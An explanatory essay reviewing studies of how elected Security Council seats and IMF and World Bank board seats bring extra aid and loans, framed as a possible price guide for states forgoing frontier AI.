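# The measured money value of seats in international bodies, and what it implies for paying states to forgo frontier AI

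## What the seats are and how money could follow them

Developing countries that win an elected seat on the United Nations Security Council receive more foreign aid and more loans while they hold it. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimated that aid from the United States rises by 59 percent. Ashwin Kaja and Werker later estimated that a seat on the World Bank's board brings about $60 million more in one kind of loan. The seat premium is the extra aid or loans a country receives while it holds a seat, compared with what it would have received without it. This premium is relevant to a bargain that no one has yet struck, in which a state agrees to forgo or limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) in return for something such as a seat in an international AI body or cash. If seats have a known money value, perhaps negotiators could work out an exchange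 rate between the two. But the studies measure the money that arrives with a seat, not what a government would pay for influence itself, which could be much more or much less.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and its decisions bind all UN members. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five can veto a resolution on anything other than procedure. The other ten are elected for two years, have no veto and may not stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members. Seven elected members can together block a resolution by withholding their votes.

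Five of the elected seats fall vacant each year. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, fills them by a two-thirds majority. The seats are divided by region: three to Africa, two to Asia and the Pacific, two to Latin America and the Caribbean, two to Western Europe and a few associated countries, and one to Eastern Europe. Regional groups usually nominate the candidates, and when a group agrees on a single name, the Assembly's vote is nearly a formality. African states go further than other groups and pass their seats around the continent in a rough rotation. This helps researchers because a country that gets a seat when its turn comes was not chosen for being unusually poor, promising or well connected that year, as the winner of a contested election might have been.

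### The boards of the IMF and the World Bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, while the World Bank lends to them for development. Both give every member country the same small number of basic votes, plus further votes in proportion to its financial stake. *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments*, an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors both lenders, puts basic votes at only 5.5 percent of the World Bank's total. The United States holds around 16 percent of the shares and China around 6 percent, according to The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*.

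Member governments leave most business to a resident board of executive directors in Washington. Each director represents either one country or a constituency, a group of countries that share a seat. A World Bank director must cast all of a constituency's votes as one block, even when its members disagree (Lombardi 2008, *The Corporate Governance of the World Bank Group*). The director also owes a duty to the bank as a whole, which pays the director's salary.

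Lombardi counted 776 items before the World Bank's board in fiscal year 2006, of which 542 concerned lending. Management negotiates each loan with the borrower, and the board then approves or rejects it, under an agreement that the bank's second president, John McCloy, pressed the board to accept in 1947. A former general counsel of the bank said in 1991 that directors may vote as they see fit but may not interfere with how staff prepare a proposal.

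Formal votes are rare. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) draws on more than a dozen interviews with directors, staff and outside observers. It describes a president who listens to the discussion and then identifies a consensus, or the lack of one, while everyone present knows how many votes each speaker represents. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020) gives a similar account of the IMF, where the United States can block any decision that needs 85 percent of the votes. Ordinary loans need only a simple majority, according to Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*.

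A small borrower that holds a seat can therefore neither approve a loan nor block one with its votes alone. If the seat still brings it money, the reason is probably what happens during board meetings or before them. Vestergaard and Wade note that an unusually forceful director from a low-ranked constituency may have more influence than the ranking suggests, and that Japan's directors have often had less, despite holding the second-largest share of votes.

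### Who holds the board seats now

Each of the two boards has 25 directors. By Vestergaard and Wade's count, six of the World Bank's directors each represent only their own country (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and France), while the other member countries share directors.

Seats are shared most unevenly in sub-Saharan Africa. One African director at the World Bank represents 23 countries, another represents 22, and a third represents only Angola, Nigeria and South Africa, according to the Bretton Woods Project article. Board elections are held every two years, so if the 23 countries took equal turns of one term each, each would hold the seat once every 46 years, compared with once every six years in the group of three. Actual rotation rules differ, and in some constituencies the largest member always keeps the seat.

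The World Bank's members agreed on the third African chair in 2010 so that each African director would represent fewer countries, but, as Vestergaard and Wade recount, three countries managed to take the new chair for themselves. People at the IMF came to see the episode as a lesson in how not to add a chair. The IMF added its own third African chair on 1 November 2024 (IMF 2024), the first enlargement of its board since 1992, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ivory Coast's Ouattara takes up third Sub-Saharan Africa seat*. Business Today NG's *IMF expands Executive Board to 25* reported that this time the 45 countries concerned moved from two constituencies into three regional ones, for Central and Eastern, Southern and West Africa. The new constituencies average 15 countries each.

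No further African seat is expected at the World Bank. Its members review the distribution of shares and votes every five years, and the latest review changed very little. In *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025 Development Committee Plenary*, Chapman (2025), a British minister, asked for concrete proposals by the following spring to give more voting power to the countries that rely on the bank most. The directors had already agreed not to recommend a board of more than 25 chairs, according to the Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025), a progress report to the ministers who oversee the bank.

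The final document, the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), records too little support for issuing new shares, which requires 75 percent of the votes, or for raising basic votes, which requires 85 percent. A proposal for a 26th chair, for sub-Saharan Africa, also failed. Low-income countries hold 2 percent of the votes in the bank's main lending arm. Their gains from the review were more modest and included a working group on their concerns and a permanent research analyst in the office of any director who represents 20 or more countries. The review's formula does little to help poor countries because it gives 80 percent of the weight to economic size and 20 percent to contributions to the bank's fund for the poorest countries. Under this formula, 144 of the 189 members already have more shares than they should.

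Vote shares at the IMF are almost as rigid. The last tangible change came from a 2010 review that did not take full effect until 2016 (Nordquist and Christoph 2024, *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*). This rigidity makes new chairs so rare that most of what researchers can learn about a board seat comes from rotation within constituencies, where the same country holds the chair in some years and not in others.

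### Grants, loans and the date of the money

The money that follows a seat can take several forms, which differ in value because a government keeps a grant but has to repay a loan. The World Bank's International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends at near-market rates to middle-income countries and to poorer ones with good enough credit. Its International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and very cheap loans to the poorest countries. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, the IBRD committed $50.2 billion and IDA $30.8 billion, according to El Balad's *مجموعة البنك الدولي*, an Arabic-language news report on the bank's annual results. An extra $60 million loan from the IBRD makes a country richer only by the part that is in effect a gift, which economists call the grant element.

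Countries also move from IDA to the IBRD. *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Martínez 2026) argues that the rules for this move are too flexible, which lets better-off countries stay eligible for IDA too long, and that the IBRD is too cautious in judging which countries are creditworthy. The timing of a move thus depends partly on the borrower's initiative. If a country happened to start borrowing from the IBRD in the year it joined the board, its IBRD loans would jump for a reason unrelated to the seat, and a study of IBRD lending alone could mistake that increase for a premium from the seat.

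The measured effect of a seat can also depend on whether a study counts commitments, the sums a lender agrees to provide, or disbursements, the sums it has paid out. Suppose a lender commits $100 million for a road in the second year of a country's term and pays it in five yearly instalments of $20 million. In a table of commitments, the entire sum falls within the term. In a table of disbursements, most of it falls after the country has left its seat.

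### Four ways a seat could bring money

Perhaps other states buy the vote. Vreeland and Dreher (2014), in a book on the Security Council, argue that powerful states such as the United States, Japan and Germany extend financial favours to elected members, both through their own aid and through the IMF and the World Bank, and expect political support in return. On their account, donors are buying legitimacy, which would explain why one might pay for a tenth or a fourteenth vote when nine are enough. If they are right, the extra money should start and end with the member's term, and be larger in years when the Council has important business. It should come from states that care about the outcome or from organisations those states influence, and members that vote against those states' wishes should receive less.

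A seat could also let its holder steer funds that the body controls. This explanation fits the lenders' boards much better than the Security Council, which has no aid budget. The pattern would be narrower than under vote-buying. A director's country should receive more from that lender but not from anyone else, and the increase should be as large in uneventful years as in eventful ones. Loans to the other countries in the constituency should also rise if the director serves the whole group, but not if directors favour their own country. The premium should grow with the constituency's voting power if directors use their votes to win the money, but there is no reason for it to do so if they rely on persuasion or courtesy among colleagues.

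A more innocent possibility is that a seat makes the holder's needs better known. Diplomats and officials from a small country meet donors every week, find out which programmes exist and learn how to write a successful proposal. The World Bank runs a scheme on roughly this principle, which brings about 30 officials from client countries to Washington for six months. The Development Committee report proposes expanding it to 35. If this explanation is right, the money should build up gradually and persist after the term ends, because the officials and donors keep what they have learned. The gains should be greatest for countries that donors had overlooked, and should come from many donors, including those with no interest in how the country votes.

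Finally, the seat itself may have no effect on aid. A country that is growing, making peace with its neighbours or becoming a regional power may win both aid and a seat because it appeals to donors and to the states that vote on seats. In that case, aid should start to rise before the election and should not fall when the term ends. Countries that got a seat only because it was their turn should receive no extra aid.

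These accounts can be true together, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, a sharp fall in aid at the end of a term counts against both the innocent explanation and the sceptical one, but it doesn't show whether the aid had been payment for votes or had been steered by the director.

### Comparing a country with itself

To test the sceptical explanation, researchers must account for the enormous differences in how much aid countries receive. The standard method is country fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time. In an invented example covering eight years, country A holds a seat for two separate terms and country B for one. For both, holding the seat adds exactly $10 million a year in aid.

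| | Years with a seat | Yearly aid with a seat | Years without | Yearly aid without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | $210 million | 4 | $200 million |
| Country B | 2 | $30 million | 6 | $20 million |
| Average over both | 6 | $150 million | 10 | $92 million |

Comparing all the years with a seat to all the years without one gives a premium of $58 million, nearly six times the true $10 million, because A receives a lot of aid every year and also sits more often. With fixed effects, the researcher first subtracts each country's own average over the eight years. A's average is $205 million, so its aid is $5 million above average in seat years and $5 million below in other years. B's average is $22.5 million, so its aid is $7.5 million above average in seat years and $2.5 million below in other years. The difference within each country is $10 million.

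Fixed effects remove only the differences between countries that stay constant over time. Suppose instead that B's aid grows by $5 million every year, from $20 million in the first year to $55 million in the eighth, and that B holds a seat in the last two years without gaining anything from it. Its aid averages $52.5 million in those two years and $32.5 million in the six before, so fixed effects alone would show a premium of $20 million even though the seat added nothing. Comparing B with other countries in the same year helps if aid is rising everywhere, but not if B's aid is rising faster than the rest. A researcher can allow for B's own trend, or look at the ninth year, when B has left its seat. If B then receives $60 million, its aid has kept growing at the same rate without the seat, so the seat did not cause the increase.

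## Security Council seats and aid from the United States and UN agencies

The 59 percent estimate for US aid comes from Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), which also estimates an 8 percent rise in aid from UN agencies. Of these two averages, only the US one is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The study's evidence on timing is stronger. The extra money arrives mainly in years of diplomatic crisis and mostly disappears when the member leaves the Council.

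### The data and the equation

The study uses two sets of records. The first covers US aid from 1946 to 2001, in 5,425 country-years (one country in one year). It combines economic and military aid and includes both loans and grants, so part of any increase is money the country has to repay. The second covers development aid from all UN agencies from 1960 to 2001, in 4,041 country-years. Elected members account for about 6 percent of the country-years in each set. Both sets leave out China, because it is a permanent member, and every country that the World Bank classed as high-income in 2003. South Korea and Singapore are therefore missing throughout, including the decades when they were poor.

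The US figures record commitments and the UN figures disbursements, so any effect of a seat should appear later in the UN data.

The basic regression is:

ln(Aid_it) = α + β·SCMember_it + γ·X_it + W_rt + η_t + μ_i + ε_it

The left side of the equation is the natural logarithm of the aid that country *i* received in year *t*. SCMember equals 1 if the country held an elected seat that year and 0 otherwise, so β is the seat premium. The country fixed effect, μ, is a separate constant for each country, and η is a constant for each year that removes changes in aid shared by all countries. W allows aid to each region *r* to follow its own smooth curve over the decades. Without it, a general rise in aid to Africa could look like a reward to the African countries that were on the council at the time. X covers circumstances that change within a country, namely a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths,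 a score for how democratic the government is and, in some versions, income per head. The other terms are an overall constant, α, and the unexplained remainder, ε. Egypt also has its own time trend because its aid soared after the Camp David accord.

Because aid is in logarithms, the proportional change in aid is e^β − 1. For US aid, β is 0.466, an increase of 59 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to about 155 percent. The estimate is significant at the 10 percent level, meaning that if seats had no effect, chance would produce a result this far from zero less than one time in ten. For UN aid, β is 0.075, an increase of about 8 percent, with an interval from a 9 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. Neither regression includes the controls in X.

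Leaving out the fixed effects and the regional curves raises the US estimate to 1.527 log points, or about 360 percent. Most of that reflects lasting differences between countries, which fixed effects are meant to remove.

### Quiet years and important years

Fixed effects alone cannot account for countries whose standing is rising, so Kuziemko and Werker used the fact that some members serve in calm years and others during crises. They counted the *New York Times* articles in each year that contained both "United Nations" and "Security Council", sorted the years into three roughly equal groups, and estimated a separate premium for each.

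In the quietest years, members received an estimated 8 percent less US aid than usual, a difference well within the margin of error. In the middle group of years they received 54 percent more, which is also not statistically significant. In important years they received almost 170 percent more, which is significant at the 5 percent level. UN aid followed a similar pattern, with no increase in the lower two groups and a 53 percent increase in important years.

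A government starts campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know what the council will be doing once it joins. Angola and Cameroon could not have arranged to be members in early 2003, when the United States wanted votes for an invasion of Iraq. A country on the rise may be more likely to win a seat, but no more so in an important year than in any other. If rising standing alone explained the premium, it would be the same in all three groups.

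The result for US aid holds when important years are instead defined as ten years that the researchers chose for their major events, including the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the first Gulf War. Under a third definition, years in which a war broke out between more than three states, the estimates have the same sign but are no longer statistically significant. Changing the sample of countries, or leaving out 1990 and 1991, gives important-year premiums between 95 and 212 percent.

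However, the estimate depends heavily on the early Cold War, since 16 of the 23 important years fall before 1970. Adding income per head to the regression, which removes more than a quarter of the sample, also narrows the gap between important and quiet years. The premium is then 110 percent in important years and 40 percent in quiet ones, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

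The published study also combines US economic and military aid, which followed different patterns. An earlier draft, *How Much is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2004), analysed them separately. Economic aid to members did not rise in a year with average news coverage of the council, but rose by 77 percent in a year with 666 articles about it, one standard deviation above the mean. Military aid to members roughly doubled regardless of coverage, and showed no clear drop after they left the council.

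The draft offers three possible reasons for the military pattern. The United States may reward members with long-term military packages. Governments friendly to the United States may be more likely both to receive military aid and to win seats. Press and congressional scrutiny may make military aid hard to use for bargaining in a crisis. If the second reason is right, some of the 59 percent average is not a seat premium. The result for important years is more reliable because it also appears in economic aid alone.

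### Before the election and after the exit

The third test follows aid from the year before a country's election to the Council to the second year after its term. The estimates control for war, democracy and income per head, and the table converts them into percentages of the country's usual aid. One asterisk marks significance at the 10 percent level, and three mark significance at the 1 percent level.

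| | US aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52%* | +7% |
| First year on the council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the council | +104%*** | +19%* |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

US aid is flat before the election, rises until the second year of membership, and then falls most of the way back to its earlier level. UN aid rises less and falls a year later than US aid. This delay is expected because the UN figures record payments.

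This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a seat merely makes a country's needs better known, since aid won that way should outlast the term. Publicity might explain the larger premium in important years, when a crisis puts the council's members in the newspapers, but only if the aid depended on continuing publicity and donors learned nothing lasting from it. A steady rise in a country's standing doesn't fit the timing any better.

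Kuziemko and Werker also pooled the years and found an average premium of 0.548 log points over the election year and the two years of service, compared with 0.048 over the three years before and the three years after. The difference is significant at the 1 percent level. For UN aid, they shifted the window one year later, and the difference falls just short of significance at the 10 percent level.

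The fall in aid after the term is less certain than the rise. The interval for the first year after exit runs from a 40 percent drop in US aid to a 150 percent increase, and the pooled test combines the years after a term with the years before it, so some lasting benefit remains possible. Aid in the election year is also hard to interpret, because the elections took place about three months before the term began, when much of the year's aid had probably been settled. Donors often know long in advance who will win and may have acted early, but annual figures don't show whether they did or whether aid was rising for another reason.

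### The UNICEF result

The Security Council has no aid budget, so a seat could bring in UN aid in one of two ways. Many governments might trade favours with the member, each using its influence over some agency. Or one powerful government might reward the member through the agencies it influences as well as through its own aid.

To tell these apart, Kuziemko and Werker repeated the analysis for the five agencies that distribute the most aid. In important years, aid from UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, rises by 63 percent for council members. Aid from the UN Development Programme rises by about 25 percent, which is not statistically significant, and aid from the World Food Programme, the refugee agency and the UN's technical assistance programme shows no clear pattern. UNICEF also has the closest ties to the US government. Every executive director from 1947 to the time of the study was American,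 and Senator Jesse Helms exempted UNICEF from his 1995 proposal to end or slash US funding for UN organisations.

The researchers take this as a sign that the United States pays members through UNICEF as well as directly. They add that it could do so without diverting other countries' money, since donors can earmark their voluntary contributions for particular projects.

The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Of the fifteen premiums estimated (five agencies in three kinds of year), only the one for UNICEF in important years is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and one such result in fifteen could easily arise by chance. The result is more persuasive because it appears at the agency and in the kind of year where we would expect it if the United States were buying votes. But the estimates for the other agencies are too imprecise to show that UNICEF differs from them.

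### Why pay for a vote with so little power

An elected member has almost no voting power by one standard measure, the Shapley-Shubik index. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An elected member does so only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members. The chance of joining ninth out of fifteen is 1 in 15, and 84 of the 3,003 possible combinations of eight earlier members meet the condition. The elected member's power is therefore 84 ÷ 3,003 ÷ 15, or 0.19 percent. Each permanent member has 19.6 percent, about a hundred times as much. Kuziemko and Werker cite these figures from a 1996 article by Barry O'Neill as a reason to doubt that anyone would bother to bribe an elected member.

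However, the index gives every order of joining equal weight, as if nobody knew how anyone would vote, whereas donors know a good deal about that. Once all five permanent members are willing to let a resolution pass, it needs four of the ten elected votes, and by symmetry each elected member then has 10 percent of the power. In early 2003, all but six members had taken sides on Iraq, and the United States needed five of those six: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The Associated Press reported "promises of rich rewards" to them, although the resolution never came to a vote.

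Votes beyond the ninth can also be worth buying. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) points out that US presidents get more public support for military action that the council has endorsed, and cites a study that found a unanimous resolution raises support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A government that wants unanimity has to win over every member, however little formal power each has.

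The votes are also cheap. Kuziemko and Werker put the average premium from the United States at $16 million a year, rising to $45 million in important years, which is very little compared with the cost of a war. In their 2004 draft, they found that the increase goes disproportionately to small countries and autocracies. In important years it was large for a country of about a million people and absent for one of about 35 million. They suggest that a small country can be satisfied with less money in total, and that an autocrat can share it among fewer people. The United States paid these sums for cooperation on the business of a particular year. They are not the price of a government's influence, because a government that accepts them keeps its seat and its vote on everything else.

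Members can be punished as well as paid. Yemen held an elected seat on 29 November 1990, when the council authorised the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it refused to support the resolution. The United States cut its aid to Yemen and ended military aid altogether, while Kuwait's allies in the Gulf expelled hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers. Cuba, also a member, opposed the United States throughout but had no US aid to lose. An average over all members includes punishments like Yemen's, so it probably understates what a cooperative member gains. It also leaves out the expulsions, which do not appear in aid statistics and may well have cost Yemen more than the aid cuts did.

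### Country-years with no aid

The size of the premium depends heavily on how the regression handles years without aid. Many countries received no US aid in some years, and zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered those country-years as $1, which has a logarithm of 0. The smallest actual amount of aid in their data is about $13,000, with a logarithm of roughly 9.5. The regression therefore treats an increase from nothing to $13,000 as equal to an increase from $13,000 to about $170 million, because both multiply aid by 13,000.

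Suppose 100 countries join the council, and aid stays the same for 95 of them but rises from nothing to $1 million each for the other five. If zero is entered as $1, the average logarithm of aid rises by 0.69, an apparent premium of 100 percent. If zero is entered as about $22,000, which has a logarithm of 10, the same aid raises the average by 0.19, an apparent premium of 21 percent.

Kuziemko and Werker reported several alternatives in an appendix. The table lists the resulting premiums in US aid, and two asterisks mark significance at the 5 percent level.

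| How country-years without aid enter | Quiet years | Middle years | Important years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As $1 (main version) | +3% | +61% | +170%** |
| As about $22,000 | −28% | +32%** | +86%*** |
| As $1, with a separate term for "no aid" | −38%*** | +22% | +58%*** |
| Dropped | −41%*** | +33%** | +40%** |

The premium in important years is positive and significant in every row, so the researchers' conclusion that the treatment of zeros does not drive their results is right about the premium's existence. It is wrong about the premium's size, because dropping the 775 country-years without aid, about 16 percent of this sample, lowers the premium from 170 percent to 40 percent (0.337 log points).

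The headline average may be even more fragile. The appendix does not re-estimate it, but the plain mean of the three groups of years gives a rough idea. In the main results that mean is 0.45 log points, close to the 0.466 that Kuziemko and Werker report for all years together. With the zeros dropped, it is 0.03, or about 3 percent. The plain mean ignores differences in how many members served in each group, so 3 percent is not a proper estimate, but it suggests that much of the 59 percent comes from countries moving between no aid and some aid.

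None of the usual explanations predicts that a seat should reduce a country's aid, as it appears to in quiet years, when aid falls 41 percent. The fall may be a side effect of dropping years with no aid from the sample. If a seat brings a small package to a country that normally gets nothing, that year stays in the sample while the country's empty years drop out, and the small package pulls down the average for members. The same thing could happen in important years, in which case the 40 percent figure is too low. In the 2004 draft, members were more likely to receive any US economic aid as the council's news coverage grew, which gives this explanation some support.

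So the main version mixes the effect on whether a country gets aid with the effect on how much it gets. For a government that already receives US aid every year, 40 percent is a better estimate of the increase in an important year than 170 percent.

UN aid has the same weakness, even though almost every country receives some. Its important-year premium is 55 percent with controls for war, democracy and income. Dropping 66 of the 3,490 country-years reduces the premium to 14 percent, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. The appendix has no such check for UNICEF alone.

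### Reshuffling the membership dates

The usual formulas may also overstate the certainty of results like these. A country's aid in one year resembles its aid the year before, so fifty years of records contain much less information than fifty independent observations would. Standard tests on such data can show effects that don't exist.

*Foreign aid funnel?*, an article in the journal *Research & Politics*, avoids the formulas by inventing false histories of Council membership. It starts from the analyses in Vreeland and Dreher's 2014 book, which had also found more money going to elected members. It then shuffles the dates on which countries served, within limits that keep each history plausible, and repeats the analysis on every false history. Since no country received aid because of a seat it never held, the results show how large an apparent premium can arise by chance. If, for example,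 only 20 of 1,000 false histories produced a premium as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The real results mostly stood out from the false ones, and the article concludes that the reanalysis "largely validates existing findings". This is reassuring, particularly because similar tests in other fields have exposed many false positives. But reshuffling only tests whether the results could be due to chance. It does not change how a study measures aid, and it cannot rule out that countries tend to win seats just as their relations with Washington improve, which would also make the real dates stand out.

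### Other donors and later data

In their 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker tested whether five donors (the United States, Germany, France, Britain and Japan) gave more aid to council members over 1960–2001. Only the United States and Germany gave members significantly more when the council was in the news. German aid to a member about doubled in a year when news coverage of the council was one standard deviation above the mean.

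The draft attributes the French and British results to their permanent seats. Both countries can put items on the agenda themselves, and because their interests were usually close to those of the United States, they could let it pay for the votes. Germany has no permanent seat and so has more reason to buy influence, but the same is true of Japan. Because an American newspaper might be a poor guide to what matters to Japan, Kuziemko and Werker recounted the articles using "Pacific" and "Korea" as search terms. Japanese aid still did not respond. This disagreement with Vreeland and Dreher, who count Japan among the states that reward members, remains unresolved. China was not among the five donors, and other researchers studied its aid separately in 2018.

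The pattern across donors also counts against the idea that a seat brings aid simply by advertising a country's needs. French and Japanese officials deal with the same diplomats and read about the same crises, yet their governments did not give more to countries on the Council.

Dreher and colleagues re-estimated the US premium with data up to 2015 and found an average of 0.168 log points, or 18 percent. The estimate is again significant only at the 10 percent level, with an interval from a 3 percent fall to a 44 percent rise. It is less than a third of the 2006 figure, but this does not show that the premium has shrunk since 2001, because the two figures measure different things. The newer study starts in 1960, leaves out military aid and counts aid paid out rather than authorised. It also measures aid in millions of dollars and adds one before taking logarithms, so a country with no aid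 is treated as if it received $1 million. In the example of 100 new members above, this method would reduce the apparent premium to about 4 percent.

Dreher and colleagues describe some large increases in US aid to new council members. Aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined in 1975. Aid to Jordan more than doubled in 2014, its first year as a member, but refugees from the war in Syria were arriving then and would have been a reason for more aid even without the seat.

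The 18 percent increase is an average, and members differed widely because the increase went to those that voted with the United States every time. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby 2026) finds that allies that support the United States on the council receive more US aid only when the president's party also controls Congress. A government that begins its campaign for a seat years ahead cannot know whether one party will hold both the presidency and Congress when it takes the seat.

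## Security Council seats and loans from the IMF and development banks

Countries enter IMF programmes and receive World Bank projects more often while they hold an elected Security Council seat, and the extra lending goes mainly to members that always vote with the United States. There is no good evidence that a seat makes an individual loan larger. The Council has no authority over either lender, but the United States and several other powerful Council members are among their largest shareholders. When Congress refuses to fund a president's foreign aid plans, the administration can still press either lender to make loans.

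### How a shareholder can reward a member

If the United States wants to reward an elected Security Council member that needs a loan, it does not have enough votes on the lender's board to approve the loan alone. Much of its influence comes earlier, while staff negotiate with the borrower and management decides what to propose. *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, by Dreher and colleagues, describes how managers shape proposals to avoid US opposition. US officials also take an active part in important discussions at both lenders.

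When the proposal reaches the board, the United States needs the agreement of other large shareholders. *Global Horse Trading*, a study of IMF lending by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), reports that the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) together hold nearly 40 percent of the votes. Each of these governments is likely to want something from the Council at some point, though they may disagree about a particular resolution, and a loan to a small country costs each of them little.

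The shareholders keep their influence after the loan is approved. The IMF pays in instalments, and a borrower should receive each one only if it has met the programme's conditions. The board has considerable discretion in judging this, so it can withhold money from a Security Council member that votes against the shareholders' wishes. Zimbabwe may have faced such pressure in 1992, when it was on the Council and had just entered an IMF programme. According to the journalist John Pilger, the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new conditions after it failed to support one resolution against Iraq, and Zimbabwe then supported eleven others.

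The World Bank's loans can serve the same purpose. Representative Henry Gonzalez told Congress in January 1991 that the US administration had "unblocked" a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the Council authorised force against Iraq, a decision China could have vetoed. The timing of a loan can also be a favour. Foncillas and colleagues cite research showing that the bank has brought loans for governments friendly to the United States before its board more quickly than usual. When an unfriendly government faced an election, payments on loans already approved tended to dwindle.

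A shareholder that pays through a lender uses mostly other countries' money and keeps the deal out of its own aid budget, where political opponents might notice it. Paying in instalments also lets it keep influence over the member. But it has to bargain with the other shareholders, and if it interferes too often, the lender will lose the reputation for neutrality that makes it useful as cover.

### How often members borrow

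*Global Horse Trading* covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, a total of 7,146 country-years. Dreher and colleagues counted a country as being in an IMF programme if it was in one for any part of the year. Countries were in a programme in 34 percent of the years in which they held an elected Security Council seat and in 28 percent of other years. Comparing each country with itself over time reduces the difference from 6 percentage points to 4.2, which is still significant at the 5 percent level. At that rate, twelve two-year terms on the Council would lead to about one extra year in a programme.

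The result also holds when the researchers control for circumstances that push countries towards the IMF, such as heavy debt payments and low investment. Missing data shrink the sample to 1,143 country-years when they include every control, but a version with fewer controls and almost 4,400 country-years gives a similar result. The finding holds when they try many combinations of controls, which is true of few findings about IMF lending.

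Among low- and middle-income countries, the unadjusted difference between years with and without a seat is more than 10 percentage points. It appears in Africa, Asia and Latin America but not in the Middle East and North Africa, where governments may be unwilling to trade votes on issues involving Israel. During the Cold War, it appears only among countries outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. This is what one would expect if votes were being bought, since NATO members would usually have voted with the United States anyway and Warsaw Pact members were unlikely to sell their votes.

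A seat brings loans only to governments that want them. Oil-rich Trinidad and Tobago did not borrow from the IMF during its 1985–86 term, and Cuba could not have borrowed in 1990 because it had left the IMF in 1964. Few governments enter an IMF programme unless they are in serious financial trouble, because the conditions are often unpopular and asking for help may alarm investors.

The timing is evidence against the idea that a seat merely draws attention to a country's needs. Participation in IMF programmes is no higher than usual in the years before and after a country's term on the Council. With controls, only the first year of membership has a statistically significant effect.

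However, one sign of vote-buying is missing. The researchers checked whether the effect was larger in years when the Council was in the news, as the premium in US aid is, and found no significant difference. They suggest that shareholders want new members to owe them a favor early, in case an important vote comes up later. This would explain why the effect comes in the first year and does not depend on a crisis, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove.

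Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected Security Council members also receive more World Bank projects. They found this increase even after accounting for economic and political conditions, lasting differences between countries, and changes from year to year that affect every country.

### The size of the loan and its conditions

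Neither of these studies finds that a seat affects the size of loans. *Global Horse Trading* concludes that Council members are more likely to get an IMF loan, but that their loans are about as large as those to countries without a seat. The researchers suggest that the IMF's own rules may limit how far shareholders can increase the amount.

On average, IMF loans do not jump in size when the borrower is on the Council, though individual cases can suggest otherwise. Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million SDR (the IMF's unit of account) in 1981, when it was not on the Council, and 300 million in 1983, when it was. But two loans to one country can differ for many reasons.

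*Bilateral or Multilateral?* reports that members that always voted with the United States received 51 percent more from the IMF, but this could reflect more frequent loans rather than larger ones. Dreher and colleagues include years in which a country borrowed nothing and add 1 million to every sum before taking logarithms, so their estimate combines the chance of getting a loan with its size. The average IMF loan in their data is 422 million SDR. Suppose that members that always vote with the United States get an additional loan of that size in seven of every 100 years on the Council, and that their other loans stay the same. This method would then show an increase of about 50 percent. The study's World Bank estimates combine chance and size in the same way, so they could also reflect more frequent loans.

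Shareholders can also reward a Council member by attaching fewer conditions to its loans. *Global Horse Trading* finds some evidence that IMF programmes for Council members contain fewer conditions. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same three researchers, also finds that members receive favourable treatment. A government may value avoiding cuts to subsidies or public wages more than a larger loan, but a premium measured only in aid and lending omits this benefit.

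The number of conditions is only a rough guide to how strict a programme is, since one demand to devalue the currency can matter more than ten about reporting. Researchers disagree about who gets lighter terms. A 2007 study by Dreher and Nathan Jensen found that countries voting with the United States in the General Assembly face fewer conditions. Foncillas and colleagues cite other work finding that countries less aligned with the United States get the lighter terms.

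### Rewards for members that vote with the United States

For many years researchers could compare members only with non-members, because nobody had assembled a full record of how members voted. Dreher and colleagues built one from UN websites, meeting minutes and the UN library in Geneva. It contains 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposals from 1946 to 2015, including 230 that a permanent member vetoed and 41 that failed to win enough votes.

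They then divided elected members into those that voted with the United States on every proposal in a given year and those that disagreed at least once. The table covers 1960 to 2015 and shows how much more money each group received than the same countries usually would. The estimates adjust for income per head and population, and those for the IMF also adjust for past IMF programmes. One, two and three asterisks mark significance at the 10, 5 and 1 percent levels.

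| | All elected members | Always voted with the US | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +18%* | +42%*** | +1% |
| IMF loans | +7% | +51%** | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +30%*** | +51%*** | +16% |

The estimates for loyal members are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 8 to 110 percent for IMF loans and 13 to 103 percent for World Bank loans. The difference between loyal and disloyal members is statistically significant for US aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans, so members that disagree with the United States may still receive extra World Bank loans.

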